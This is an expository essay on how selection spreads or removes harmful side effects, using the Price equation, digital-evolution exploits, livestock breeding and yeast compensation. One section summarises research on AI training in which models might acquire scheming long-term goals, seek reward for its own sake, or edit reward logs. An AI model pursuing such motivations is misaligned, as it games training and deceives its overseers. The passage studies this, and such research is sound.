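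Antoine Cully and colleagues used digital evolution to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk with all six feet off the ground, but evolution produced a gait in which it turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. A designer who cared about the robot's appearance might call this an exploit, but the gait is useful for a robot that may lose the use of its feet.

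Researchers can't always tell an exploit from an improvement immediately. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for a task that involves passing on the correct one of several input signals, and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected a fault in the scoring, but when they tested the solution on every possible case, it was right every time. The solution exploited the order in which the software evaluated the rules, which supplied part of the logic. The rules might fail in software that evaluates them in a different order, much as Thompson's circuit failed outside its usual temperatures.

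In work by Laura Grabowski and colleagues, digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One organism avoided this by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. A fixed count would stop the organism in the wrong place on a trail of a different length, so a researcher who wanted it to follow any trail would have reason to call the same solution an exploit.

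## The view that a side effect's fate depends on its covariance with the score

In the Avida experiment that rewarded only EQU, selection removed most of the other functions but left OR in the descendants of two ancestors. Neither a general rule that selection removes side effects nor one that it produces them fits both results.

A third view holds that a side effect spreads, even if it does harm, when candidates with it score higher on average than candidates without it, and becomes rarer when they score lower. Covariance measures this relationship. It is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together across a population, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

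### The Price equation

George Price published an equation for this in 1970 and later generalised it. The equation applies to anything that leaves copies or descendants. The derivation below follows *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012).

Suppose type *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population, and each of its members leaves *wᵢ* copies. Biologists call *wᵢ* fitness, and its population average is *w̄*. If candidates leave copies in proportion to their score, fitness is the score multiplied by a constant. Let *zᵢ* be the amount of some trait in type *i*, and *z̄* its population average. For a side effect that is either present or absent, *zᵢ* is 1 or 0, and *z̄* is the share of candidates that have it.

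In the next generation, descendants of type *i* make up *qᵢwᵢ*/*w̄* of the population. Their average trait is *zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*, where Δ*zᵢ* is any change that happened during copying. The change in the population's average is therefore

Δ*z̄* = Σ *qᵢ*(*wᵢ*/*w̄*)(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*) − *z̄*

The part without Δ*zᵢ* equals (E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*)/*w̄*, where E means the average over the parents. The expression in brackets is the definition of covariance, so

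Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The first term is the change due to selection. The second, the transmission term, covers every way offspring differ from their parents, including mutation, and gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

In Haldane's balance between mutation and selection, the selection and transmission terms cancel, as Frank showed in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011).

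Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line for fitness against the trait. If every candidate has the side effect, the variance is zero, so selection can't reduce it, however much it lowers fitness. Some candidates must first lose it through mutation.

### A costly side effect that spreads

Suppose four programs out of ten have a side effect and a fitness of 1.2, while the other six lack it and have a fitness of 1.0. Average fitness is 1.08. The average of *wz* is 0.48, so the covariance is 0.48 − 1.08 × 0.4 = 0.048. Dividing by 1.08 gives 0.044, so if copying is exact, the side effect goes from 40 to 44.4 per cent of the population in one generation.

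The side effect itself lowers fitness by 0.05. It spreads because all four carriers also have a useful function worth 0.25, which the other six programs lack. Frank describes a way to divide the covariance between two such causes. If *y* records whether a program has the function,

Cov(*w*, *z*) = −0.05 × Var(*z*) + 0.25 × Cov(*y*, *z*)

The variance and the covariance on the right are both 0.24, because the function and the side effect always occur together. The side effect's own harm to the score contributes −0.012 and the function contributes 0.060, for a total of 0.048 again.

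Nobody could work out the 0.05 and the 0.25 from these ten programs alone. Programs with both features are fitter by 0.2, which would also be true if the side effect added 0.2 and the function added nothing. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to disable one feature and measure fitness again.

Imperfect copying could stop the spread. If one in ten copies of a carrier lost the side effect through mutation, the transmission term would be −0.044, and the share would stay at 40 per cent for that generation.

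### How the side effect disappears again

Suppose a mutation produces a program with the function but not the side effect, and its fitness is 1.25. Against carriers alone, this variant has an advantage of about 4 per cent and grows from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 225 generations. Karev's *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* gives the formula used here. If each type has a constant fitness *w*, its share after *t* generations is proportional to its initial share multiplied by *wᵗ*.

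The same formula shows what happens if all three types compete from the start. Suppose the improved variant makes up 1 per cent of the population, and carriers and plain programs make up the rest in their original ratio of four to six.

| Generation | Plain programs | Function with side effect | Function without side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% | 39.6% | 1.0% |
| 25 | 1.4% | 92.1% | 6.5% |
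| 50 | under 0.1% | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 1.1% | 98.9% |

Selection more than doubled the side effect's frequency in the first 25 generations but had removed it by generation 200, so the conclusion depends on when the side effect is measured. Its direct fitness penalty stayed the same throughout, but its covariance with fitness changed from positive to negative. At first, most programs without the side effect also lacked the function, so carriers were fitter than average. Once improved variants outnumbered plain programs by more than four to one, carriers were less fit than average.

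If the side effect did not lower fitness, programs with the function would have a fitness of 1.25 whether or not they had the side effect. Once the plain programs were gone, the covariance would be zero and selection would never remove the side effect, though chance or mutation still might.

### When each of the other views is right

On the covariance view, selection removes a side effect if its carriers score worse than the alternatives present in the population and mutation restores it more slowly than selection removes it. The removal view is therefore right wherever a side effect's harm to the score eventually brings about both conditions.

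Exploits raise the score, so their covariance with it is usually positive, and selection spreads them. This agrees with the view that selection produces exploits. But the covariance can turn negative if a proper solution appears that scores higher than the exploit, or if someone changes the score. Selection will then make the exploit less common.

Stronger selection can make a side effect spread when weaker selection would have reduced it. Suppose four programs out of ten have a side effect that makes their performance erratic. One of them scores 2 and the other three score 0.5, while the six programs without it all score 1. If programs leave copies in proportion to their score, the share with the side effect falls from 40 per cent to 36.8 per cent in the next round. If they leave copies in proportion to the square of their score, it rises to 44.2 per cent, because the best program leaves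 a much larger share of the copies.

Two rounds of the weaker selection would also produce 44.2 per cent if offspring inherit their parents' scores exactly. In this simple model, stronger selection produces the same change sooner. In a small population, stronger selection could also eliminate a rare variant before it could improve, which Karev's formula doesn't include.

### Motivations that cause their own selection

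In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a counterpart for AI in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. It describes the spread of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI model that influence its actions. A robot might have a pattern that makes it reach out when it sees rubbish. If picking up rubbish earns reward, training strengthens that pattern. In general, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training, or the developers, to increase that influence.

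A motivation, in this framework, is a pattern that makes a model choose actions it expects to lead to a particular result. The essay considers a model that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that grades its work. Several motivations could earn the maximum:

- a desire for reward itself, or for influence over how the model behaves after training
- a long-term goal, such as making paperclips, that gives the model a reason to earn reward now and gain power later
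- a collection of narrower desires, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together cover everything the reward measures.

All of these motivations can produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart, just as shaking Sober's toy couldn't show whether size or colour mattered. They may lead to very different behaviour once the model has other opportunities. The motivation developers intend often earns less reward than the others. For example, if some tests contain errors, a model motivated only to write correct code will lose reward on them.

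The framework relies on causes as well as correlations. Suppose a model has a motivation to increase the reward recorded in a log file. If it can do this only by passing the tests, training will strengthen the motivation. If it can instead edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the edit satisfies the motivation but does not strengthen it, and the motivation stops correlating with the training reward.

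The prediction depends on both how well a motivation earns reward and how likely it was to arise in the first place. The essay calls this likelihood an implicit prior. For example, imitating human writing in early training makes some motivations more likely than others. The huge number of goals that could lead a model to scheme raises the prior for scheming as a category, while the extra reasoning a schemer needs lowers it.

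Karev's formula has a similar structure because it multiplies a type's initial share by its accumulated fitness. With the 4 per cent advantage from the worked example, a type that started a thousand times rarer than its rival would need about 170 generations to become as common. Steps of AI training aren't generations, so this isn't an estimate for a real model, but it shows why an unlikely motivation can stay rare even when it earns more reward.

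The essay offers a framework for reasoning and reports no experiments. According to the essay, the order of events in training might matter too much for the framework to be useful. For example, a model punished early for a crude exploit might never try a subtler one that would have scored well. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen adds that the framework omits the effect of a model's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of its motivations. He also expects cultural processes to shape models' motivations once models communicate and remember more effectively.

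### The objection that the equation forecasts nothing

Critics of the Price equation accept that it is true but say it is empty, because it only rearranges a calculation that could be done directly. Anyone who knows the fitness and traits of all the parents, and what their offspring inherited, can already work out the new average trait. Frank recounts that van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the opponent.

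The equation also covers only one generation at a time. In the worked example, the covariance starts at +0.048 and later becomes negative, but the starting value does not indicate this change. Biologists call this limitation dynamic insufficiency, and according to Karev, the biologist Richard Lewontin seems to have been the first to point it out.

Defenders largely accept these points. Frank himself called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that the equation is meant to define selection rather than predict evolution. For side effects, this definition is useful because it separates the effects of selection from those of copying, and shows that whether a trait spreads doesn't depend only on how much the trait itself lowers the score.

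*The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* raises a more technical objection, that Price's equation treats every relationship as linear, even when it is not. Gardner answers that the slope of the best-fitting line, multiplied by the variance, gives the correct change in the average no matter how badly the line fits.

That is right, but the average can stay the same while selection changes the distribution. Suppose equal numbers of robots have strides of 1, 2 and 3, with fitnesses of 1, 2 and 1. The covariance between stride and fitness is zero and the average stride stays at 2, even though selection strongly favours the middle stride. Frank points out that *z* can be any measurable quantity, including the squared distance from the average. The average squared distance falls from 0.67 to 0.5 in one generation. The equation is correct for each quantity, but a researcher has to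 choose the quantity that matters.

Forecasts therefore require further assumptions. The figure of 225 generations depends on the assumptions that fitness stays constant and that offspring are exact copies. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation can make predictions only with added causal assumptions, which can be wrong. They imagine a gene that raises fertility but also makes its carriers move to a place with high radiation, which lowers their survival and increases mutation. The gene then affects both terms of the equation, so neither term isolates a single cause.

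With suitable assumptions, covariance can forecast real changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the equation closely tracked traits the reward didn't target. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used covariance to predict how a language model would respond to changes in its reward, and they got the direction right in all 20 cases where their forecast was consistent. They also encountered the limit that critics describe, as their ranking of experimental changes by how far the reward would outpace real quality held for the first 30 steps of training but had reversed by step 200.

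### Where the three views disagree

Since the equation is true by definition, no experiment can decide whether it holds. Evidence can show how often selection meets the conditions that each view depends on. There are five main points of disagreement:

- Does the harm count in the score? People who expect selection to remove side effects think that most harms eventually cost something. People who expect it to produce them think that designers routinely leave important harms out. On the covariance view, even a harm that counts can spread if it comes with a larger benefit. In the worked example, the side effect would have to cost more than 0.25 before its carriers did worse than plain programs.
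- Can selection separate the side effect from what earns the score? The removal view expects a variant without the side effect to turn up sooner or later. This may not happen if one gene or parameter affects both traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Until such a variant appears, the covariance view predicts that the side effect will persist even at a cost.
- Do repairs hold? If exploits are a passing phase, each correction to the score should leave fewer of them. If they are a normal product of selection, candidates should keep finding new ones. The covariance view predicts that a repair will work against the exploit it penalises, but makes no general prediction about what will replace it.
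- What does stronger selection do? It might remove costly side effects faster, or it might find exploits that weaker selection would have missed. On the covariance view it can do both, depending on which candidates have the highest scores.
- Do gradients change the answer? Gradient descent calculates the effect of each parameter separately, which might prevent side effects from hitchhiking. But traits that share parameters could still change together, and Frank has argued that learning and natural selection follow a common mathematical rule.

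## Does a harm disappear once it counts in the score? Evidence from animal breeding

Livestock breeders have long selected animals on a score. They record traits such as growth rate or milk yield, breed from the best animals and leave many other traits unrecorded. Several times they have noticed an unrecorded trait getting worse and added it to the score. These cases test the claim that selection removes a harm once the harm counts in the score.

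### How selecting one trait changes another

Breeders call a change in a trait they didn't select a correlated response. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for predicting it. If breeders select on trait 1, trait 2 changes in the next generation by

*CR* = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r* × *σ*₂

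Here *i* is the intensity of selection, or how far the chosen parents exceed the average, in standard deviations. The terms *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences. Trait 2 has standard deviation *σ*₂. The genetic correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise the other. Its sign sets the direction of the change, much as the sign of the covariance does in the Price equation.

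Suppose dairy farmers breed from the best 38 per cent of their cows by milk yield, which makes *i* about 1. The heritability of milk yield is about 0.30. The unselected trait is days open, the number of days between calving and the next conception, with a heritability of only 0.03 and a standard deviation of, say, 60 days. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* puts the genetic correlation between the two at about 0.35. Days open then increases by

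1 × 0.548 × 0.173 × 0.35 × 60 ≈ 2 days per generation

No farmer would notice an increase of two days per generation among cows that differ by months, but ten generations would add about 20 days. This prediction is rough because the estimates of this correlation that Rauw and colleagues collected range from 0.15 to 0.68, which gives an increase of about one to four days per generation.

### Animals selected for growth

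Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 references on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. The clearest harms were in broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. Broilers gained 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams in 1996, according to figures the review combined from two sources. In one comparison, 9.7 per cent of a commercial strain from 1991 had died by 42 days of age, against 2.2 per cent of an unselected strain from 1957. A leg bone disorder affected 47.5 per cent of the commercial birds and 1.2 per cent of the unselected birds.

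The two strains came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the entire gap. But other experiments also suggest that selection for growth can harm health. When a bacterial disease broke out among turkeys, it killed 11.8 per cent of a line selected for body weight and 1.6 per cent of an unselected control line. The choice of score also mattered. Severe leg-bone disease affected 28 per cent of male chickens from a line selected for weight at six weeks, compared with 3 per cent of those from a line selected for needing less feed per kilogram of growth.

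The results for pigs and cows were less consistent. Boars selected for lean growth had weaker legs than unselected ones, but the effect in females was smaller, and another experiment found no significant effect on front-leg soundness. Cows with genes for high milk yield generally had a higher risk of udder infections and a lower risk of ovarian cysts. Rauw and colleagues suggest that chickens suffered most because breeders selected them hardest, for little besides body weight, and because chickens have short generations. Since they were looking for undesirable effects, their review can't show how often selection for production leaves other traits unharmed or improves them.

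The review explains the harms using resource allocation theory. An animal can't use the same food for both growth and fighting infection. Selection for growth may make an animal eat more, but it can also increase the share of food that goes to growth. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first.

If selection removes unwanted side effects, such harms should eventually lower the score. Breeders have sometimes prevented this by compensating for the harm themselves. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. In a wild population, this would have stopped the increase in weight, but breeders switched to artificial insemination and continued selecting for heavier birds.

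Belgian Blue beef cattle had calves so large that caesareans became almost routine. Breeders usually notice such effects only afterwards, because it takes time to recognise that they are not a coincidence, according to *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024) on the Dutch textbook site Groen Kennisnet. Texel sheep had similar trouble, but the share of births needing help fell once breeders selected against difficult births. *Negative effects of animal breeding* predicts that correcting the problem will take many generations in Belgian Blues, where the situation is more complex.

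The UK's Farm Animal Welfare Committee later linked past breeding for productivity to skeletal disease, metabolic disease and lameness in livestock. It also reported that the situation was improving, because many breeding goals now included welfare traits such as disease resistance. A change in goals is weaker evidence of improvement than a fall in the number of lame birds would be, so for broilers the evidence that the harm grew is much stronger than the evidence that breeders have fixed it.

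### Fertility in Holstein cows

The record for Holsteins, the main dairy breed in the United States, covers both periods. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that a cow's average annual milk yield rose from 6,309 kg in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004. Over the same forty years, the time a cow took to conceive grew by about 30 days.

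Farm management also changed in those years, but a herd at the University of Minnesota helps separate its effects from those of selection. From 1964, researchers kept one line of Holsteins without selection and bred another for milk, under the same management. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. This is strong evidence that selection for milk reduced fertility, since worse management would have affected both lines.

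American breeders had no national genetic measure of cow fertility until daughter pregnancy rate was introduced in 2003. *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, 2026) defines it as the predicted percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that will become pregnant in each 21-day period, compared with the breed's average. Breeders combine it with other measures in a selection index, which multiplies an animal's predicted genetic merit for each trait by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on fertility in the main American index, Net Merit, increased in 2006.

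The trend then changed, but only after a delay. In the official evaluations of August 2021, the average breeding value for daughter pregnancy rate was about 13.6 percentage points lower for Holstein bulls born in 2008 than for those born in 1975. The average was slightly higher for bulls born later. Some delay is normal. Rauw and colleagues had warned that a new breeding programme takes five to ten years to change the genetic trend in commercial animals. The same evaluations showed fertility still declining in Jerseys, another dairy breed.

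Part of that trend came from a measurement error. The old formula assumed that farmers wait 50 days after a calving before trying to get the cow pregnant again, with a 20-day grace period. A farmer who deliberately waited 80 days could therefore make healthy cows look genetically infertile. According to CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluations*, such errors made the genetic trend appear flat or even declining.

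CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) shows a clearer upward trend for Holsteins under the revised formula, which uses waiting periods estimated for each herd and year. CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026) reports that the average for a fixed group of Holstein bulls rose by 1.22 points between April and August 2026. One point corresponds to about four fewer days open, so the revision amounted to about five fewer days open per cow, although the animals had not changed.

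The revision makes the genetic recovery look stronger, but genes aren't the only reason cows now conceive sooner. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that the observed pregnancy rate has risen more since 2000 than its genetic component. Better management, including programmes that schedule insemination for a set time, accounts for much of the remaining increase.

The genetic component is real, however. That review describes a study in herds that used the same breeding programme for all their cows. First-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant after 165 days, compared with 195 in the bottom quarter. For older cows, the figures were 140 and 176 days.

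Genomic selection, which predicts an animal's merit from its DNA, also began in this period. Breeders could now choose young bulls without waiting for their daughters to grow up and produce milk. In 2016, García-Ruiz and colleagues reported that since its introduction in 2009, the age of Holstein bulls' parents had fallen to about two and a half years, from about seven for sires and four for dams. Yearly genetic gains had risen to as much as twice their earlier rate for production traits, and as much as four times for traits with low heritability, such as fertility.

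Genomic selection therefore probably accounts for much of the speed of the recovery. It doesn't explain why fertility rose, because more accurate selection for milk alone would be expected to reduce fertility faster. Rauw and colleagues warned in 1998 that DNA technology could have this effect. To measure how much the new index contributed, researchers would need a line of cows, much like Minnesota's unselected cows, that was still bred using the old score after 2003 and kept under the same management.

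### Hens selected by the cage

Hens in shared cages sometimes peck each other to death, so farmers often trim their beaks. A breeder who scores each hen on her own laying and keeps the best may make the problem worse, because the score leaves out the harm a hen does to others.

Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of twelve lays 10 extra eggs because she gets more food, while each of the other eleven lays 5 fewer. Selecting hens by their own egg counts favours her, even though the cage produces 45 fewer eggs in total. Selecting whole cages by their total works against her.

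*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment, begun in 1982, that applied the second method to White Leghorns. Muir housed each family, the offspring of one cock, together in a cage and kept or rejected the entire family. The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as in an unselected control line whose hens lived alone (9.1 per cent). Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, partly because more hens survived.

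A later comparison tested three lines at the same time, which rules out improved conditions over the years as an explanation. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes how researchers took a new sample of the commercial line from which the experiment had started. In the twenty years since, its breeders had selected hens for productivity in single-bird cages. The researchers put this line, the group-selected line and the unselected control in both single cages and cages of twelve. They didn't trim beaks or dim the lights, which commercial farms do to limit pecking.

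| Line | Deaths by 58 weeks in cages of twelve |
|---|---|
| Commercial, selected in single cages | 89% |
| Unselected control | 54% |
| Selected by whole cage | 20% |

The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, but the group-selected hens laid the most in cages of twelve. Commercial hens were housed alone during selection, so pecking couldn't affect their scores, yet the line became much more dangerous to cagemates. Commercial breeders may have changed other things about the line over twenty years, but the result is consistent with a correlated response, in which selecting for a high score also increased a harm that the score left out.

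Muir and colleagues selected two populations of Japanese quail, housed in cages of 16, by the same score, each bird's own weight at 43 days. Birds in one population lived with half-siblings, while those in the other were assigned to cages at random. Selection increased weight about ten times as much in the family groups as in the random groups, where the gain was not significant. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were also lower in the family groups, at 6.6 per cent compared with 8.5 per cent.

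A quail that attacks its half-siblings reduces the weight of birds that often carry the same genes. The harm therefore lowers the scores of other birds with those genes, even though each bird is still scored only on its own weight. The covariance view predicts this, because housing half-siblings together changed how aggression was related to the score.

### What another trait costs

When two desirable traits are negatively correlated genetically, adding one to a selection index slows progress on the other. The slowdown can be small if breeders only want to stop the added trait from declining. Suppose they know every animal's genetic merit exactly, and milk yield and fertility have a genetic correlation of −0.35. (The sign is negative because high fertility means few days open.) The table compares indexes with different weights on fertility, with each trait measured in genetic standard deviations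 and the gain from selecting for milk alone set at 100.

| Weight on fertility, with milk at 1 | Change in milk yield | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | −35 |
| 0.35 | +94 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +87 | +16 |
| 1 | +57 | +57 |

Holding fertility steady costs 6 per cent of the progress in milk, while improving both traits equally costs 43 per cent.

In practice breeders don't know genetic merit exactly, and fertility is particularly hard to judge because so little of its variation is genetic. If they had only one record of each trait per animal, with the heritabilities from the earlier example and no overall correlation between the records, holding fertility steady would reduce progress in milk by about 41 per cent. Better information about fertility, from many daughters or from DNA, makes that loss smaller, which is one reason genomic selection and the fertility measure worked well together.

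Rauw and colleagues accepted that broader breeding goals would mean slower increases in production. Holstein breeders show little sign of running out of genetic variation, though. Cole and Null, in *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle*, estimate that the limit for milk yield is at least 2.6 times the best genomic value they observed. They calculated the limit for each trait separately, so one cow may not be able to reach all of them.

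### Harms still outside the index

The American merit indexes now combine nearly 50 traits, and CDCB bases their weights on economic value. A disease therefore gets a weight in proportion to the money it costs farmers, however much the cow suffers, and a painful condition that costs them nothing would get no weight.

Harms that breeders don't measure may also grow faster once breeders select against the ones they measure. *Genomic dairy cattle breeding risks and opportunities for cow welfare* warns that welfare traits without systematic records may be under more negative pressure than udder health, which breeders monitor. It adds that nobody outside the Nordic countries systematically records clinical disease, so the genetic trends in Holstein populations elsewhere are unknown. Selection for cow survival should offset some of the damage, because unhealthy cows tend to leave the herd earlier.

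Even a trait included in the score may change in a way the score's designers didn't intend. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* lists several ways a cow can get a high daughter pregnancy rate. She may start ovulating sooner after calving or conceive after fewer inseminations. She may also show more obvious sexual behaviour, so farmers are more likely to notice when to inseminate her. That helps on farms where people watch for the signs, but would matter less on farms that inseminate on a fixed schedule.

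Faster selection has increased inbreeding as a side effect. When breeders rely heavily on a few outstanding families, more calves have related parents and inherit identical stretches of DNA from both. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016.

Breeders also need good records before they can safely include a harm in the score. CDCB introduced national measures of calves' resistance to diarrhoea and respiratory disease in August 2026 but didn't immediately add them to its indexes. One bull had a respiratory score of 22 per cent, so far from the others that CDCB began looking for ways to correct the calculation. If the measure had already been in the index, breeders might have used that bull widely because of a statistical fault. Measures of hoof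 health and mobility are still in development.

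## Can a side effect be separated from the trait that is selected? Evidence from biological evolution

Breeders can add fertility to a selection index, but this helps only if some cows have genes for high fertility as well as genes for high milk yield. Likewise, natural selection can reduce a harmful side effect and keep the benefit only if some individuals have the benefit with less of the harm.

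### Pleiotropy and linkage

A harmful trait can accompany a useful one for two genetic reasons. In pleiotropy, a single genetic change affects several traits. In linkage, two separate changes lie near each other on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both or neither.

Recombination can break linkage. When animals make eggs and sperm, paired chromosomes exchange segments, and an exchange between the two changes can produce a chromosome with only the useful one. If *c* is the chance of such an exchange in each generation, then without selection the association between the changes after *t* generations is

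*Dₜ* = *D*₀(1 − *c*)*ᵗ*

where *D* measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. For changes on different chromosomes, *c* is 0.5 and the association halves every generation. If *c* is 0.01, halving takes 69 generations, and if it is 0.0001, about 6,900.

Recombination cannot separate two changes if every chromosome carries both, because the exchanged segments are then identical. It also cannot separate them in clones. ffrench-Constant and Bass (2017), in *Does resistance really carry a fitness cost?*, note that aphids that reproduce asexually may keep particular combinations of insecticide-resistance genes together.

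In pleiotropy, a single mutation causes both the benefit and the harm, so recombination cannot separate them. Reversing the mutation would remove both. Selection might instead favour a different mutation that brings the same benefit without the harm, if one exists. The other possibility is compensatory evolution, in which a change elsewhere in the genome reduces the harm.

A harmful mutation is often easier to compensate for than to reverse, because many mutations can offset the defect, while usually only one restores the original DNA. *From Bad to Good* cites an estimate of about 12 possible compensating mutations for each harmful one, based on 129 harmful mutations in various organisms. In one virus, about 70 per cent of recoveries from a harmful mutation came through compensation.

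### Adaptation followed by repair

*A model of developmental evolution* (Pavlicev and Wagner, 2012) proposes that adaptation regularly causes harm that selection then repairs. A mutation spreads because it improves one trait, but disturbs others that depend on the same gene. Once the mutation is common, selection favours further changes that restore the disturbed traits. Pavlicev and Wagner call this the selection, pleiotropy and compensation model.

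Mouse limbs illustrate how a side effect might be separated from the selected trait. The front and hind limbs develop under largely the same genetic programme, with local factors that adjust the result, as Pavlicev explains in *Evolution of Development by Natural Selection*. A mutation in the shared programme that improves the hind limb could make the front limb worse. A later mutation that acts only in the front limb could correct that harm without undoing the improvement in the hind limb.

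Repairing a side effect depends on mutations differing in which traits they affect. Suppose a mutation improves the hind limb by 3 units and worsens the front limb by 1. A second mutation that improves the front limb by 1 and leaves the hind limb unchanged would repair the damage. If every available mutation changed the hind and front limbs in the ratio 3 to −1, no mutation could improve the front limb without worsening the hind limb.

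A compensating mutation may also be harmful until the original one has spread. Suppose it raises fitness by 2 per cent in individuals with the original mutation and lowers it by 1 per cent in the rest. If a share *p* of the population has the original mutation and the two combine at random, the compensating mutation's average advantage is

0.02*p* − 0.01(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above one-third, so in this example the side effect has to become fairly common before selection favours its repair.

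If an adaptive mutation disturbs three traits and each needs one repair, three of the four changes that selection favours are repairs. Pavlicev and Wagner therefore suggested that most of the signs of adaptation found in genomes could come from compensation rather than from improvements.

The model could also explain why related species sometimes build the same body part using different genetic instructions. *Divergent mechanisms regulate conserved cardiopharyngeal development and gene expression* describes distantly related sea squirt species whose embryos develop in much the same way, although the DNA switches that control their genes often don't work in each other's cells. The paper offers frequent compensating changes as a speculative explanation. Such differences fit the model, but they don't show which change came first or whether it was useful.

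### Recovery from a missing gene

*The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution* (Szamecz, Boross and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest direct test of compensation. The researchers took 187 strains of baker's yeast, each of which had one gene deliberately deleted and grew at least 10 per cent more slowly than normal yeast. They kept four populations of each strain, or 748 in total, for about 400 generations, moving a small sample of each to fresh food every two days. They also evolved 22 populations with no harmful deletion, to measure how much yeast improves just by adapting to the laboratory.

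As the removal view would predict, growth improved more in populations with a missing gene than in the controls, by an average of 23 per cent compared with 5 per cent. For 68 per cent of the missing genes, at least one of the four populations improved disproportionately more than the controls.

Selection restored growth, though, without returning the cells to their original state. When the researchers measured gene activity in eight strains, typically only 10 to 30 per cent of the genes whose activity was disturbed by the deletion had moved significantly back towards normal levels. Populations that lacked the same gene also recovered in different ways. On average, two such populations shared only 5.3 per cent of their mutated genes.

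The evidence suggested that mutations more often made a missing gene's function less necessary, or limited the damage from its loss, than replaced the function directly. In one exception, yeast without a gene for part of the ribosome, which makes proteins, gained extra copies of a nearly identical gene that did the same job.

These repairs also had side effects. Szamecz and colleagues tested 237 evolved populations in 14 environments, most of which the yeast had not encountered during the experiment. The populations grew better than their unevolved ancestors in 52 per cent of the combinations of population and environment, and worse in 8 per cent. A repair that evolves in one environment can therefore be useless or harmful in another, although it is more likely to help.

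The yeast gene *MDM34* helps move fatty molecules into mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy. In one population that lacked the gene, a mutation in another gene, *MGA2*, partly made up for the loss, but not in acidic conditions. The same mutation was harmful in yeast that still had *MDM34*.

The researchers also returned *MDM34* to four evolved populations. In three of them, the mutations acquired during recovery were harmful on balance once the gene was back. Compensating for a defect can thus make it harder to reverse, because the later mutations have adapted the organism to it.

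Large defects were more likely to be repaired than small ones, possibly because mutations with slight benefits needed more than 400 generations to spread. Szamecz and colleagues also suggest that a badly impaired cell can benefit from a wider range of mutations, including some with harmful side effects. Either way, selection is slowest to repair mild side effects, which people are also most likely to overlook.

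The researchers deleted the genes deliberately, so this experiment shows that yeast can repair harm, but it doesn't show that useful mutations usually cause harm. *Changes in the distribution of fitness effects and adaptive mutational spectra* started with yeast that had already acquired one useful mutation in an environment where glucose was alternately plentiful and scarce. This first mutation changed which later mutations were beneficial. As an interpretation of this pattern, the researchers suggest that some second mutations might compensate for side effects of the first, such as weaker responses to stress.

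### Insecticide resistance in blowflies

The Australian sheep blowfly is a better test of the whole sequence. Farmers used the insecticide diazinon against it, and a mutation in an enzyme gene made some flies resistant. The mutation also disturbed the flies' development. The bristles of resistant flies differed more between the left and right sides, which biologists treat as a sign that development has gone slightly wrong.

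A second gene, the modifier, reduced this harm. Freebairn, Yen and McKenzie (1996), in *Environmental and genetic effects on the asymmetry phenotype*, scored three sets of bristles and found that asymmetry was about 50 per cent greater in resistant flies without the modifier than in flies with it. Ordinary flies with neither resistance nor the modifier were about as symmetrical as those with the modifier.

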